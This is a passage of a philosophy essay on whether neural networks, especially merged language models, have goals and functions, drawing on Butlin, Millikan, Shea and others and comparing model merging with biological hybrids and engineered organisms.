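R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where DQN's best estimate is already 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door starts at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9·10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises even though opening the door scored nothing. A move that earns 1 point and leads to no later reward can never be worth more than 1, so DQN comes to open the door because of the later reward that makes possible.

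Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and thinks it is what gives a system goals. The system must have learned to respond differently to different inputs, and the learning must have used information about how outputs affect later inputs in order to raise reward over a whole episode. Butlin says that a robot following a programmed route through a maze is not an agent, because it takes useful steps but has learned nothing. He says the same of a program that learns from reward which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

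In Butlin's view, a DQN still has goals after its weights are frozen, since it still makes its moves because such moves led to rewards. If goals required continued learning, most released models could not have any, because their weights no longer change.

Butlin's most debatable verdict is that a network trained only to predict an agent's actions is not itself an agent, even if the two behave identically. Suppose someone records what a trained reinforcement learner does in every situation, then trains a second network to predict those actions. This is supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct answer each time, as AlexNet was. Later rewards influenced the second network only by shaping the data it learned from, and its own training would have run the same way on a list of arbitrary actions.

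This has an odd consequence when developers combine specialist models by training a student model to imitate them. If the student learned purely by imitation, it would lack its teachers' goals even if no test could distinguish it from them. A follower of Millikan might still say that it has their functions. The student responds as it does because its teachers responded that way, and it would have responded differently if they had, so its responses look like reproductions of theirs.

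Butlin argues that a perfect mimic of a skilled player has no goals, because its training was of the same type as that of AlexNet, an image classifier. But AlexNet is much more obviously not an agent than the mimic is. Butlin also says that his account describes only one of several things people mean by a goal, and that it still needs testing against animals and other organisms.

By the same reasoning, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals. In training, its predictions never affected what came next, although when it writes, each word it produces becomes part of its input. Butlin mentions reinforcement learning from human ratings without saying whether it would give the model goals. The answer may depend on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, early words affect later ones and the rating covers the whole sequence, much as in a game. If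 the whole answer is one output, a one-question conversation looks more like the slot machines.

Models that learn by reinforcement to use tools over many steps fit Butlin's description more clearly. The two Gemma copies do not fit it because they were fine-tuned by imitation, which could have given them functions but not goals.

### What pre-training and fine-tuning each stabilise

Most philosophers who apply historical theories to language models have asked whether the models represent anything, rather than whether they have goals. Both questions depend on whether training can give a network's internal states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it can, and that the function of a configuration of weights is whatever it did to reduce error during training. They are less sure that language models have desires and intentions, which in their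 view also require stable dispositions to act. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's approach to the two main stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and training adjusts it to better match the actual text. Nothing discourages a false continuation if it is the likeliest one. In fine-tuning on human preferences, people compare answers and may favour honest and helpful ones. Training can then make an answer less likely because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, while a fine-tuned one can have the task of giving true answers.

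He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard the news. Both kinds of model still answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. The pre-trained model has succeeded, because that is still what people write, but the fine-tuned model has made a mistake.

The difference can affect how researchers score experiments. In 2023 Chen and colleagues disturbed the internal "maps" of cities in two pre-trained models and counted how many geography questions the models then answered correctly. Williams argues that they should have measured how probable the models' answers were as text.

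Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree about fine-tuning but expect more from pre-training. They describe predicting text as a model's proximate function, which it may perform by way of an ultimate function such as tracking some part of the world. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found internal patterns that marked each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When they changed a square's pattern from the opponent's to the player's, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that training kept these patterns because they tracked the board. They expect this only in limited areas, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as a game's.

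Williams could accept much of this. He allows that a pre-trained model might track real facts as a step towards predicting text. Part of the network would then have the function of tracking the world, while the whole network's task would still be prediction.

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, finds it odd that fine-tuning should matter so much, since pre-training produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and function are separate, so a short round of training may add little skill and still change what counts as a mistake. If they are right, the length of a task vector is a poor guide to how much that training contributed to a model's function.

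An ordinary fine-tuned model therefore already has two histories, which can imply different verdicts on an answer such as "Warsaw". Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on recent selection seems to favour the fine-tuning. Garson could say that the model has both functions and that they conflict. But fine-tuning at least starts from the pre-trained model, whereas the parents of a merged model were trained separately.

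### Whether gradient descent is selection

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ. The traits of members that leave more descendants become more common. Gradient descent, which trains most networks through small corrections, instead adjusts a single network.

Suppose a two-weight network y = w1·w2·x has both weights at 1, an input of 1 and a target of 2. Its output of 1 is too low, and raising either weight would bring it closer to the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21. No rival network with weights of 0.9 existed for training to eliminate, so training here looks more like repair than selection.

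Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different disanalogy, that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something and so make it clear what counts as normal or abnormal pursuit of a goal. But optimisation alone seems too weak a requirement, because a ball rolling into a valley also moves towards a minimum, and it doesn't malfunction if it gets stuck halfway. Their reply also doesn't explain how there can be selection without a population.

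Butlin deals with this more directly by comparing the network to a whole population rather than to one organism. Dispositions and combinations of weights persist or change within a system during learning, much as traits spread or disappear within a population during evolution. In both cases, outputs have effects, the environment returns feedback, and the feedback determines what stays, whereas a rolling ball has no such loop. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but on his version of it, having only one network is no objection.

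A subtler difference is that a trait spreads because of what earlier instances of it did, whereas a step of gradient descent depends on what a small change would do. The new weight of 1.1 is set before it has had any effect. But training continues over many examples, and a weight tends to stay the same only while the outputs it contributes to have low error. Each step is then like a mutation directed at reducing error, and selection happens when later steps leave the change in place.

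This might satisfy a theorist who cares about persistence in general, but probably not Garson, whose definition requires similar individuals that share a resource. Perhaps patterns inside a network compete in this way, because once one pattern has removed an error, less error remains to strengthen another. Showing that they do would require evidence about how training shapes them.

Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right because, like selection, it builds complex systems that reliably achieve results. He therefore doesn't have to show that learning is a kind of selection, though critics may find his list of processes too convenient. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that developers make many choices in designing a model, which gives it at least as much of a selective history as other artefacts have.

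Some kinds of training do select among real variants. Reinforcement learning favours the higher-scoring of a model's own answers. Developers also keep some checkpoints and discard others, as Wortsman and colleagues did when they added models to their average only if they improved it. So even if gradient descent is not selection, rewarded behaviour and the checkpoints developers kept would still have histories of selection. The functions most in doubt would be those that come from pre-training and imitation.

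### Replies to Swampman

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language-model version of Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical double of a person that forms by chance. In their version, the random starting weights of an untrained network happen to match those of a fully trained one. They accept that the untrained network's internal states represent nothing, and that there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others mistaken.

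They also imagine a network that has had only pre-training but ends up by luck with the same weights as a fine-tuned model. It would have whatever functions pre-training can give but lack those that come from fine-tuning. Three networks with identical weights could therefore have three different sets of functions.

Millikan defends such verdicts by arguing that scientific kinds group things that are alike for a reason, which is why studying some members teaches us about the others. Human hearts are alike because of their shared ancestry. Swampman's heart resembles them by coincidence, so in her view he is not a test case for a theory of function, just as he is not a member of the human species.

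Shea concedes less. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that he accepts that a new Swampman's internal states have no settled content, but thinks they gain it once Swampman starts learning from his surroundings. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give their accidental network functions. This makes the historical view easier to accept, but it also makes the history look less important. A few minutes of learning would change almost nothing in Swampman's brain, yet they are supposed to determine whether it represents anything.

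Philosophers of cognitive science have since recast the objection so that it doesn't assume Swampman has thoughts. Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both test their subject's memory and perception, record his brain activity and build models of what he represents. It is hard to see why either would do worse. If removing the history makes no difference to these explanations, they probably never depended on it. Researchers similarly infer that part of an animal's brain isn't needed for a task if the animal can still do the task after losing it, although they first have to check that another part hasn't taken over.

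Millikan's point about kinds doesn't answer this version. Her defenders say that a scientific kind should be defined by its role in science, but here the kind fills that role without the history.

The argument applies only to explanations of how a system does things, not why such systems exist, and it concerns representation rather than malfunction. If lightning created a copy of a man with a failing heart, a historical theorist would say that only the original heart is malfunctioning, since the copy was never supposed to pump. A cardiologist would treat both patients the same way. That may show that malfunction doesn't depend on history, or only that doctors care more about keeping a patient alive than about what his heart is for.

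The same test works for networks. Suppose one laboratory studies a trained model and another studies a network that has the same weights by chance. Both would record the same internal activity and predict the same outputs. Given the complete weights, neither would need the training history to work out what its network computes. The history would explain why the trained model has those weights, and historical theorists base their standard for calling an output a mistake on that explanation.

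## Which history counts: six answers compared

Historical theorists could give at least six answers when asked which history gives a merged model its functions. Philosophers developed these theories for organs, instincts and single networks, so the table's links to theories and the verdicts on merged models below are extrapolations, not published positions.

| Answer | History that gives the merged model its functions | Closest theories |
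|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | None, until someone trains the merged model or selects it over rivals | Neander, Godfrey-Smith, Garson |
| Dominant parent | That of the parent with the most influence on the merged model | Millikan, if the merged model counts as a copy of that parent |
| Part by part | For each part, that of the parent it came from | Millikan, Neander |
| Common ground | Only what every parent's training favoured | Millikan, Neander |
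| Choice of merge | Whatever led people to keep this merge instead of others | Wright, Garson, Millikan |
| Partial indeterminacy | All of them, with no settled function where they conflict | Millikan, who allows borderline cases |

Four cases show where the answers differ. The averaged Gemma model still refuses most jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera contains whole blocks from two parents. In the two-weight network, averaging two parents trained to output 0 can produce a model that outputs x, a behaviour neither parent had. In the Gemma model, averaging also cancelled the ability to grade.

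### Is an averaged weight a copy?

Several of the answers rely on descent, so they apply only if merging copies something. According to *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a teaching handout on Millikan's theory, a copy must share properties with its original, and a law must explain why it does. It isn't enough that the original helped cause the copy.

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, finds two elements in the idea of copying, a resemblance and a suitable causal link. When a merge averages parent weights of 0.70 and 0.40, the resulting weight of 0.55 has a causal link to both parents but lacks the resemblance, because it has neither parent's value.

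Some weights in an averaged model are copies of the base model's, inherited through both parents. If neither fine-tuning run changed a weight, both parents have the base model's value, and so does their average. When both parents are LoRA fine-tunes, this is true of every weight matrix to which neither run attached an adapter.

A merged model's behaviour can also be a copy of a parent's even when its weights are not. The averaged Gemma model refuses nearly as many jailbreaks as the refusing parent, and it would probably refuse fewer if that parent had learned to refuse fewer, so the resemblance comes from the parent. The case for calling the grading skill a copy is much weaker, because so little of it survived.

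### What a merged model could inherit

On the fresh-start answer, no history counts until the merged model has its own record. Selected-effects theories treat new biological traits the same way. A new trait may help a bacterium survive from the first day, but as The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains, it has no function under these theories until selection has favoured it over generations. The fresh-start answer handles new behaviour well because nobody has to trace it to an ancestor.

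The view that merging resets a model's history handles small changes badly. Suppose someone mixes 0.1% of one model into another and no test can detect the difference. The view implies that every part of the second model has just lost its function, which is hard to believe. A defender could say that only large changes reset the history, but would then need a principled threshold.

The dominant-parent answer needs a measure of dominance, and the obvious measures give different results. The two Gemma parents had equal mixing weights, but the refusing parent had the longer task vector, and more of its behaviour survived. Although mixing weight and vector length are facts about how the merge was made, neither reliably predicts what the merged model does. Surviving behaviour is more informative, but using it undermines the historical view. If a parent's standard applies only when the merged model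 already meets it, the model can hardly ever fail, and the main appeal of looking at history was that it could explain failure.

Copied blocks suit the part-by-part answer. The Chimera's routed experts are exact copies of R1's, so they plausibly keep whatever functions they had in R1, including any they now perform badly. But the network around them has changed. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) stacked intact layers from different language models and found that rescaling the signals between layers helped. Removing the rescaling from one finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent, although every layer still had its original weights.

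Averaging leaves no such parts. Treating each task vector as a part causes trouble when a vector is subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues made a model less toxic by subtracting a task vector obtained by training on toxic comments. If the vector kept its old function, the edited model contains a part that is supposed to produce toxic text but reduces it instead. It makes more sense to say that the researchers gave the vector a new function when they used it to reduce toxicity.

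The common-ground answer is the most cautious of the answers based on descent, and it works well when the parents have similar histories. All 72 CLIP models learned the same task, so their average can inherit it. If developers trained both parents of a two-weight network to output 0, an average that outputs x has made an error. If they trained both parents to output x and the average outputs 0, as happens when the parents' weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the average has malfunctioned even though nobody damaged it.

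Common ground helps little where the parents' training conflicts. Training the grading copy almost eliminated the original Gemma model's refusals of jailbreaks, so a behaviour that both parents inherited from their base may not be one that both histories favoured. What both histories favoured may be as general as producing fluent, relevant text, which doesn't settle whether the model should grade a dangerous medical prompt or refuse it.

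| Answer | Gemma average's refusals | Chimera's copied experts | New output x, after both parents learned 0 | Gemma average's lost grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | No function yet | No function yet | Neither a function nor an error | Not a failure |
| Dominant parent | A function if the refusing copy dominates | R1's functions if R1 dominates | An error | A lost function if the refusing copy dominates |
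| Part by part | No verdict | R1's functions | No verdict | No verdict |
| Common ground | Not a function | Only functions that both parents' training favoured | An error | A lost function |
| Choice of merge | A function if people kept the merge for it | Whatever people kept the merge for | A function if people kept the merge for it | A malfunction only if people kept the merge for grading |
| Partial indeterminacy | A function, except where the two trainings conflict | R1's functions, but perhaps no settled goal for the whole | An error | No settled fact |

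### Malfunction or lost function

When a behaviour is cancelled, the model may still have the function but fail to perform it, which is a malfunction, or it may no longer be supposed to perform it, which is a lost function. In *Biofunctions* (2021), Millikan describes two ways a thing can keep a function it doesn't perform. It can be malformed, like a deaf ear, which still has the function of enabling hearing. Or it can be well formed but lack the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed.

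For copied blocks, an experiment could help tell these apart. If a block performs badly in the merged model but works again once it is back among its original layers, its surroundings in the merged model caused the failure. This test can't be run on an averaged model, which has no undamaged block to put back. If the Gemma average still has the function of grading, it is more like the deaf ear, or like another of Millikan's examples, a mispronounced word that nobody understands but which keeps the function of the word the speaker was copying.

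Whether the averaged model still has the function of grading depends on how bad a copy can be before it no longer counts as a copy. Suppose someone lowers the grading parent's mixing weight from 1 to 0 in a thousand small steps. The merged model starts as the grading parent, for which a wrong grade is a malfunction, and ends as the refusing parent, which was never supposed to grade. Neither Millikan's conditions nor the arithmetic determines the step at which the function disappears. A sharp drop in accuracy wouldn't determine it either, because malformed things can keep their functions.

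This is the best argument for partial indeterminacy. Millikan accepts that her category has many borderline cases, although she thinks there are fewer in nature than in imagined worlds. People can produce them at will by merging models. The indeterminacy needn't spread to everything the model does. Nothing in either Gemma copy's fine-tuning calls for refusing an ordinary harmless question, so refusing one would be a mistake. On a dangerous medical prompt, one copy's training favoured giving a number and the other's favoured refusing, so the averaged model may have no settled function there.

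Garson would probably describe the same prompt differently. He allows one thing to have conflicting functions, so he could say that the model is supposed both to grade and to refuse, and must fail at one. On that view the model malfunctions whatever it does. On the indeterminate view there may be no fact about whether it has malfunctioned, and no test of its behaviour could decide between the two views.

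### Choosing among merges as selection

People rarely keep the first merge they make. They try several and keep the best, so a merged model can have a history of selection even if it has had no training. Wortsman and colleagues used a simple version of this for the more accurate of their two CLIP averages, which they call a greedy soup:

1. Measure each fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out images, about 2% of the training set, and sort the models from best to worst.
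2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model with those already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen, and otherwise discard it.
5. Continue to the end of the list.

If the best model scores 80.0% and the average of the top two scores 80.4%, the second model stays. If adding the third then lowers the score to 80.1%, the procedure drops it and tries the fourth with the first two. In the real experiment, the final soup included five of the 72 models. A similar run with ViT-G, a larger image model, kept 14 of 58.

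Unlike gradient descent, this procedure compares variants that actually exist. At each step two soups compete for one place, and the winner becomes the basis of the next comparison. Garson's theory doesn't require the soups to reproduce, because it also covers what Roloff calls "persistence functions" in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. It is debatable whether two soups are enough of a population, but competing for a single place looks much like sharing a resource.

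Only some of the winner's traits become functions. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it do better on average, and selection for it only when having it causes them to do better. He discusses a toy that filters marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles, but they get through because they are round, so the selection is for roundness.

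The procedure did not select the greedy soup for its robustness, just as the marbles were not selected for their colour. On five collections of unusual images, such as sketches, the soup averaged 50.75% accuracy, compared with 47.83% for the best single model, but the procedure never scored those images. The plain average of all 72 models, which involved no selection among them, did better still, at 51.45%. Averaging therefore seems to produce the robustness, and choosing among soups can't make robustness one of the soup's functions. If a developer adopted averaging because it makes models robust, however, robustness would help explain why the averaged model exists, and so could be one of its functions.

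Akiba and colleagues searched more widely. They merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel, all three descended from the same base. The search adjusted six numbers, a mixing weight for each parent and the share of each parent's changes from the base to keep. An evolutionary algorithm proposed a batch of settings, scored the resulting merges, and chose the next batch from near the settings that scored well. After 1,000 trials, the team kept the merge with the highest accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct if its last number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

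| Model | Separate Japanese maths problems correct | General Japanese score |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge by the same method, with standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Merge that the search chose | 52.0% | 70.5 |

The chosen merge solved some problems that all three parents had failed to solve. It is hard to count solving them as a function of the merge based on the parents' histories, but the search gives a reason to, because this merge was selected for solving such problems in Japanese. A new behaviour can therefore be a function without later training, provided that the score depended on it.

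The general Japanese score, an average of nine tests including mathematics, is harder to interpret. Without mathematics, the Japanese parent averages 70.6 and the chosen merge 73.1, so some of the improvement lies outside what the search measured. The comparison with colour might apply here too. But the merge also got better at reading comprehension, and understanding a question probably helps in solving it. If so, the search selected for reading as a means to the correct answer. On JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the merge scored 65.7 against the Japanese parent's 72.1. By the standard of the search, that drop is a side effect rather than a malfunction.

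The search would also have rewarded a merge that reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so someone could argue that the winning merge's function is only to give the right number. Millikan's reply to such puzzles is that traits usually have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next. The merge could have the function of reasoning correctly and, through that, of giving the right number. This works if the winning merge scored well because it reasoned well, which the score alone doesn't establish.

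Developers also select models more than once. *From Toys to Games* describes a version of Sober's toy with four platforms, whose holes get narrower towards the base, so a ball has to pass several filters. Likewise, a team might choose a merge for its mathematical ability and then release it only if it passes a safety test. The safety test could make refusing harmful requests a function of the released model, even though the team didn't consider refusals when choosing the merge.

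A more basic doubt is whether selecting something explains why it has the traits it has. Matthen illustrates this with tigers in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*. If plain tigers starve because prey can see them coming, selection explains why most tigers are striped. But Sober thinks it doesn't explain why any particular tiger is striped, because that tiger inherited its stripes. Matthen has argued the opposite, and Millikan points out that a trait that helped an ancestor survive also helps explain why that ancestor's descendants exist.

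For merges, which history counts seems to depend on how people search. If someone makes 50 random merges and keeps the best, the choice explains why that merge is in use but not why it has the weights it has. In a greedy soup or an evolutionary search, later candidates build on earlier winners, so past success helps determine the final merge's weights. But the search by Akiba and colleagues set only six numbers, while the parents' training set the billions of weights that those numbers combined. Choosing a merge can give the model a function even if the parents' histories remain the main explanation of how the model performs it. The search gave the three parents similar mixing weights but kept the largest share of changes from the Japanese model, so it did not reveal a dominant parent.

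Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, repeated the process over many generations. Their method, M2N2, keeps an archive of models, merges two of them at a time, and adds the result if it beats the worst model in the archive. The added model can then be a parent in later merges. Each training example also has a limited number of points, which are shared among the models that get it right. If only one model recognises a badly written 7, it gets all the points for that example, but if four recognise it, each gets a quarter. The points are almost literally the shared resource that Garson requires. When the team reduced the competition for them, the archive settled sooner on worse solutions.

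In one experiment, the archive began with random networks for recognising handwritten digits, each with 19,210 weights. The method merged the networks and added random changes, without gradient descent. The final classifiers had no trained parents, so their functions can't come from earlier training. If they have the function of recognising digits, it comes from generations of selection among merges.

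Some searches involve less competition. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that evolutionary search takes a lot of compute because it has to test so many candidates. Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next, can find merges that perform competitively with far fewer tests. It needs fewer tests partly because it never builds merges that it predicts will be poor. Millikan describes functions as arising when a trait wins out over actual competitors, so merges that were never built don't count as competitors.

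A merge that had no rivals may still get a derived function from the plan behind it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) holds that human purposes have functions that match their content, and on her theory products can derive functions from those purposes. If someone averages the two Gemma copies to get a model that both grades and refuses, the average derives both functions from that plan, and its poor grading is a malfunction. Poor grading would not be a malfunction if someone made the same average only to study interference. The weights would be identical in both cases, so on this view the model's functions depend partly on its maker's purpose, which even a complete record of the parents' training would leave out.

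### A reward-trained parent and an imitation-trained parent

None of this yet gives the merged model a goal in Butlin's sense, which requires learning that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards. Suppose one parent learned by reinforcement to use software tools over many steps, while the other learned by imitation to reply politely. Only the first parent meets Butlin's condition. His paper doesn't discuss merging, so we can only infer what he would say about the average of the two.

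Read strictly, his condition excludes the averaged network, because that network has never learned anything. But a downloaded copy of the tool-using parent has never learned anything either, and it would be odd if copying a model's file removed the model's goals. If copying weights can preserve goals, perhaps averaging them can too, when the relevant behaviour survives. The case for goals is at least stronger for the averaged network than for Butlin's mimic, which only learned to predict a reinforcement learner's actions, because the average includes weight changes that reward produced.

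Butlin's account also applies to individual outputs. An output is an action if the system produces it because of the right kind of learning, and he notes that not all of an agent's outputs are actions. The merged model's tool calls could therefore be actions while its polite phrases are not. One could check this by removing the tool-using parent's task vector and seeing which outputs change. Butlin adds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. A merged model could likewise be more or less of an agent.

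A behaviour that neither parent showed would be the hardest to classify. If the averaged model started saving backup copies of files before risky steps, this would probably not be an action on Butlin's account, because no training favoured it for its later benefits, even though it looks like planning.

A search over merges might change that, though the one by Akiba and colleagues wouldn't, because the answer to one mathematics problem has no effect on the next. A search that scored merges on whole multi-step tasks would come closer. Butlin accepts as agents some learners that record only the total reward following each action, not which situations the action leads to. He also says a suitable history may involve either learning or selection. But those learners link reward to particular actions, while the search scores only whole models, and it is unclear whether he would accept such coarse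 feedback.

If the averaged model has a goal, the imitation-trained parent doesn't supply a competing one, because only the other parent learned from reward over many steps. The imitation-trained parent contributes functions and may interfere with the pursuit of the goal. In that respect, this case is easier than a merge of two parents trained by reinforcement on different rewards, which could pass on conflicting goals.

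### Training after the merge

Developers such as Cohere train their models again after merging, which gives the merged model a history of its own. Whether functions can pass through averaged weights then no longer matters much for the behaviour this training shapes. If the training is reinforcement learning over many steps, the merged model can also meet Butlin's condition directly. It is less clear what happens to behaviour that the later training does not shape.

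Suppose a developer retrains the Gemma average on grading alone until it grades as well as its grading parent did, and the model still refuses most jailbreaks. Someone who counts the parents' histories can say that the training repaired an old function. On the fresh-start answer, grading is the model's first and only function, even though it also refuses jailbreaks.

Godfrey-Smith's restriction to recent selection leads to a similar result if the merge and everything before it are too old to count. The training run after the merge contained no jailbreaks, so nothing in it would have corrected the model if it had stopped refusing. If the model later complies with a dangerous request, the developer can't call that a malfunction. A defender could reply that the refusal training is still recent, but would then need to define "recent" for networks. Evolution has generations, whereas a training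 run can be measured in hours, examples or weight updates, which give different answers about how long ago the refusal training was.

Later training might give a behaviour a function without changing any weights. If a merged two-weight network already outputs x and a developer trains it to output x, the error is zero at every step, so the weights stay at (1, 1). The training would have corrected any other output, but none occurred. Theorists who require selection over actual competitors should say that this training gave the output no function, while those who require only that feedback keep a behaviour stable could say that it did.

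## Hybrids and engineered organisms as precedents

A mule's mother is a horse and its father is a donkey. Its heart clearly has the function of pumping blood, because selection favoured pumping in both lines. The common-ground answer, that a thing inherits whatever all its parents' histories favoured, is most convincing in cases like this. Hybrids are more informative when they have traits that neither parent has. Engineered organisms also raise the question of whether a designer's plan can supply a function that ancestry does not.

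### Hybrids outside their parents' range

Some hybrids are taller, hardier or otherwise more extreme than both parents, which biologists call transgressive segregation. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* (Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick, 2012) mentions hybrid sunflowers that thrive in extreme habitats. The simplest cause is that each parent carries some genes that raise a trait and others that lower it, and a later descendant happens to inherit the raising genes from both.

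Suppose two genes affect a plant's height, and every plant has two copies of each. A plant with no tall versions grows to 80 cm, and each copy of the tall version A or the tall version B adds 10 cm. One parent has two copies of A and none of B, and the other has two of B and none of A, so both grow to 100 cm. Their offspring all get one A and one B, and also grow to 100 cm. But if those offspring are crossed with each other, the two genes separate and recombine:

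| Tall copies inherited | Height | Share of grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 cm | 1/16 |
| 1 | 90 cm | 4/16 |
| 2 | 100 cm | 6/16 |
| 3 | 110 cm | 4/16 |
| 4 | 120 cm | 1/16 |

Ten of every sixteen grandchildren differ in height from both original parents, although every gene came from one of those parents and still has the same effect.

Transgressive traits are common in hybrids. In 1999 Rieseberg, Archer and Wayne reviewed 171 studies of hybrids and found at least one transgressive trait in 91% of them. Of the 1,229 traits in those studies, 44% were transgressive. Such traits were most common in crosses between inbred, cultivated plants of one species and least common in crosses between wild animal species, so the overall figures partly reflect which crosses breeders choose to make. Rieseberg, Widmer and colleagues (2003) concluded in *The genetic architecture necessary for transgressive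 segregation is common* that both natural and domesticated populations often have the mixture of opposed genes needed to produce them.

When effects simply add up, averaging can't produce novelty in this way, because an average always lies between the parents, like the uniform 100 cm of the first generation. But adding full task vectors can produce it. If the base is the 80 cm plant, each parent's changes add 20 cm, so adding both sets gives 120 cm.

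New behaviour in an averaged network has a different biological counterpart, in which genes interact. Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick describe a model by the biologist Patrick Bateson in which mutation A spreads in one population and mutation B in another. Neither mutation has a notable effect alone, but a hybrid with both has a new and useful trait. The older Dobzhansky–Muller model has the same structure, except that the combination is harmful and can leave hybrids sterile or unable to survive. As with the cross term between two task vectors, nobody could discover the effect by studying either population alone. In plants, researchers detect additive effects more often than interactions, though this may be partly because interactions are harder to detect.

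The closest match to averaging comes from fish jaws. Bite force depends on the force of the jaw muscle multiplied by the jaw's leverage. Suppose one parent has a muscle force of 4 and a leverage of 0.5, and the other has 8 and 0.25, so both bite with a force of 2. A hybrid halfway between them has a muscle force of 6 and a leverage of 0.375, so it bites with a force of 2.25, which is harder than either parent. Averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives a two-weight network a new output for the same reason.

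Holzman and Hulsey (2017), in *Mechanical Transgressive Segregation and the Rapid Origin of Trophic Novelty*, studied this effect in 35 species of cichlid fish from Lake Malawi. They measured the jaws and simulated second-generation hybrids for all 595 pairs of species. On average, 12% of a pair's hybrids fell outside the parents' range for bite force, 14% for suction and 34% for the linkage that pushes the upper jaw forward. These figures count individual hybrids, so they aren't comparable with the 44% of traits above. Useful novelty was rarer. About 18% of pairs had some offspring near a mechanical optimum that neither parent species occupied, but on average only 3.5% of a pair's offspring were near any optimum. If merges are similar, new behaviour may be fairly common, but people would usually have to search for useful new behaviour.

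For bite force and suction, closely related species produced a larger share of hybrids outside the parents' range. Related parents tend to have similar values, so their range is narrow and easy to exceed. *Phenotypic novelty in experimental hybrids is predicted by the genetic distance*, another study of cichlids, links novelty to greater distance between the parents. The disagreement depends partly on how novelty is measured. For example, a merged model that scores 81% when both parents score 80% is also outside their range while doing hardly anything new.

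### What seedless watermelons are supposed to be

These experiments measure how often new traits appear, not whether the traits have functions. Kingma takes up that question in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, using the example of seedless watermelons. Growers produce them by crossing two parental lines that both have seeds. The hybrids are infertile, so growers have to repeat the cross every time.

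Kingma argues that a seedless watermelon is supposed to be seedless because people liked earlier seedless watermelons enough to make more of them, and that this standard can't come from its parents. Kingma calls these earlier hybrids indirect ancestors, since growers' knowledge of the cross carries the trait from one generation to the next. Something similar happens without people in ants. Soldier ants descend from queens and males that lack the soldiers' distinctive traits, but soldiers that defend their colony well help its queen produce more soldiers like them.

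This is a serious problem for the common-ground answer. Selection favoured making seeds in both parental lines, so that answer implies that every seedless watermelon is malfunctioning. If Kingma is right, a hybrid's purpose can be to lack a behaviour that both parents had.

The same could be true of merged models. Suppose a company merges two specialist models and finds that the result gives shorter answers than either. Customers like the short answers, so the company repeats the merge whenever it updates the specialists. On Kingma's account, brevity would become a function of the later merges, though neither parent was ever brief. The first merge wouldn't have that function unless its makers had planned for brevity or chosen the merge for it. The later merges would get the function from earlier uses of the same recipe, without having to beat a rival.

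Kingma argues that seedlessness doesn't have a function only in the sense that a tool does, even though it exists to please people. Kingma compares it to nectar, which exists to please bees, though nobody concludes that its function is only bee-made. This distinction matters little for merged models, since their functions don't need to be biological.

### Designed organisms

An organism built from scratch seems to have no ancestors. In *Organism and Artifact?* (2013), the philosopher Sune Holm calls such organisms "Paley organisms" after William Paley, the theologian who compared living things to a watch that must have had a maker. Holm argues that historical theories can't properly account for their functions. His best-known example is Arto, an imaginary cell that engineers design only to survive and reproduce. Arto's membrane controls what enters and leaves. If the membrane tears, Arto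 dies, but a theory based on natural selection implies that nothing has malfunctioned, because selection never shaped that membrane.

Holm prefers an organisational theory like that of Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009). Roughly, a part has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. Arto's membrane has a function from the first day, since it keeps the cell alive and the cell rebuilds it. A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax that feeds it. Mossio and colleagues exclude flames by requiring the system to produce distinct parts that help maintain it in different ways.

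Holm's theory would probably assign no functions to a language model, merged or not, because nothing a model outputs repairs or rebuilds its weights. People do keep useful models running, but that is closer to growers repeating a cross than to a cell repairing its membrane. Under this theory, there is therefore no need to choose between the parents' histories, but there is also no standard that the model could fail to meet.

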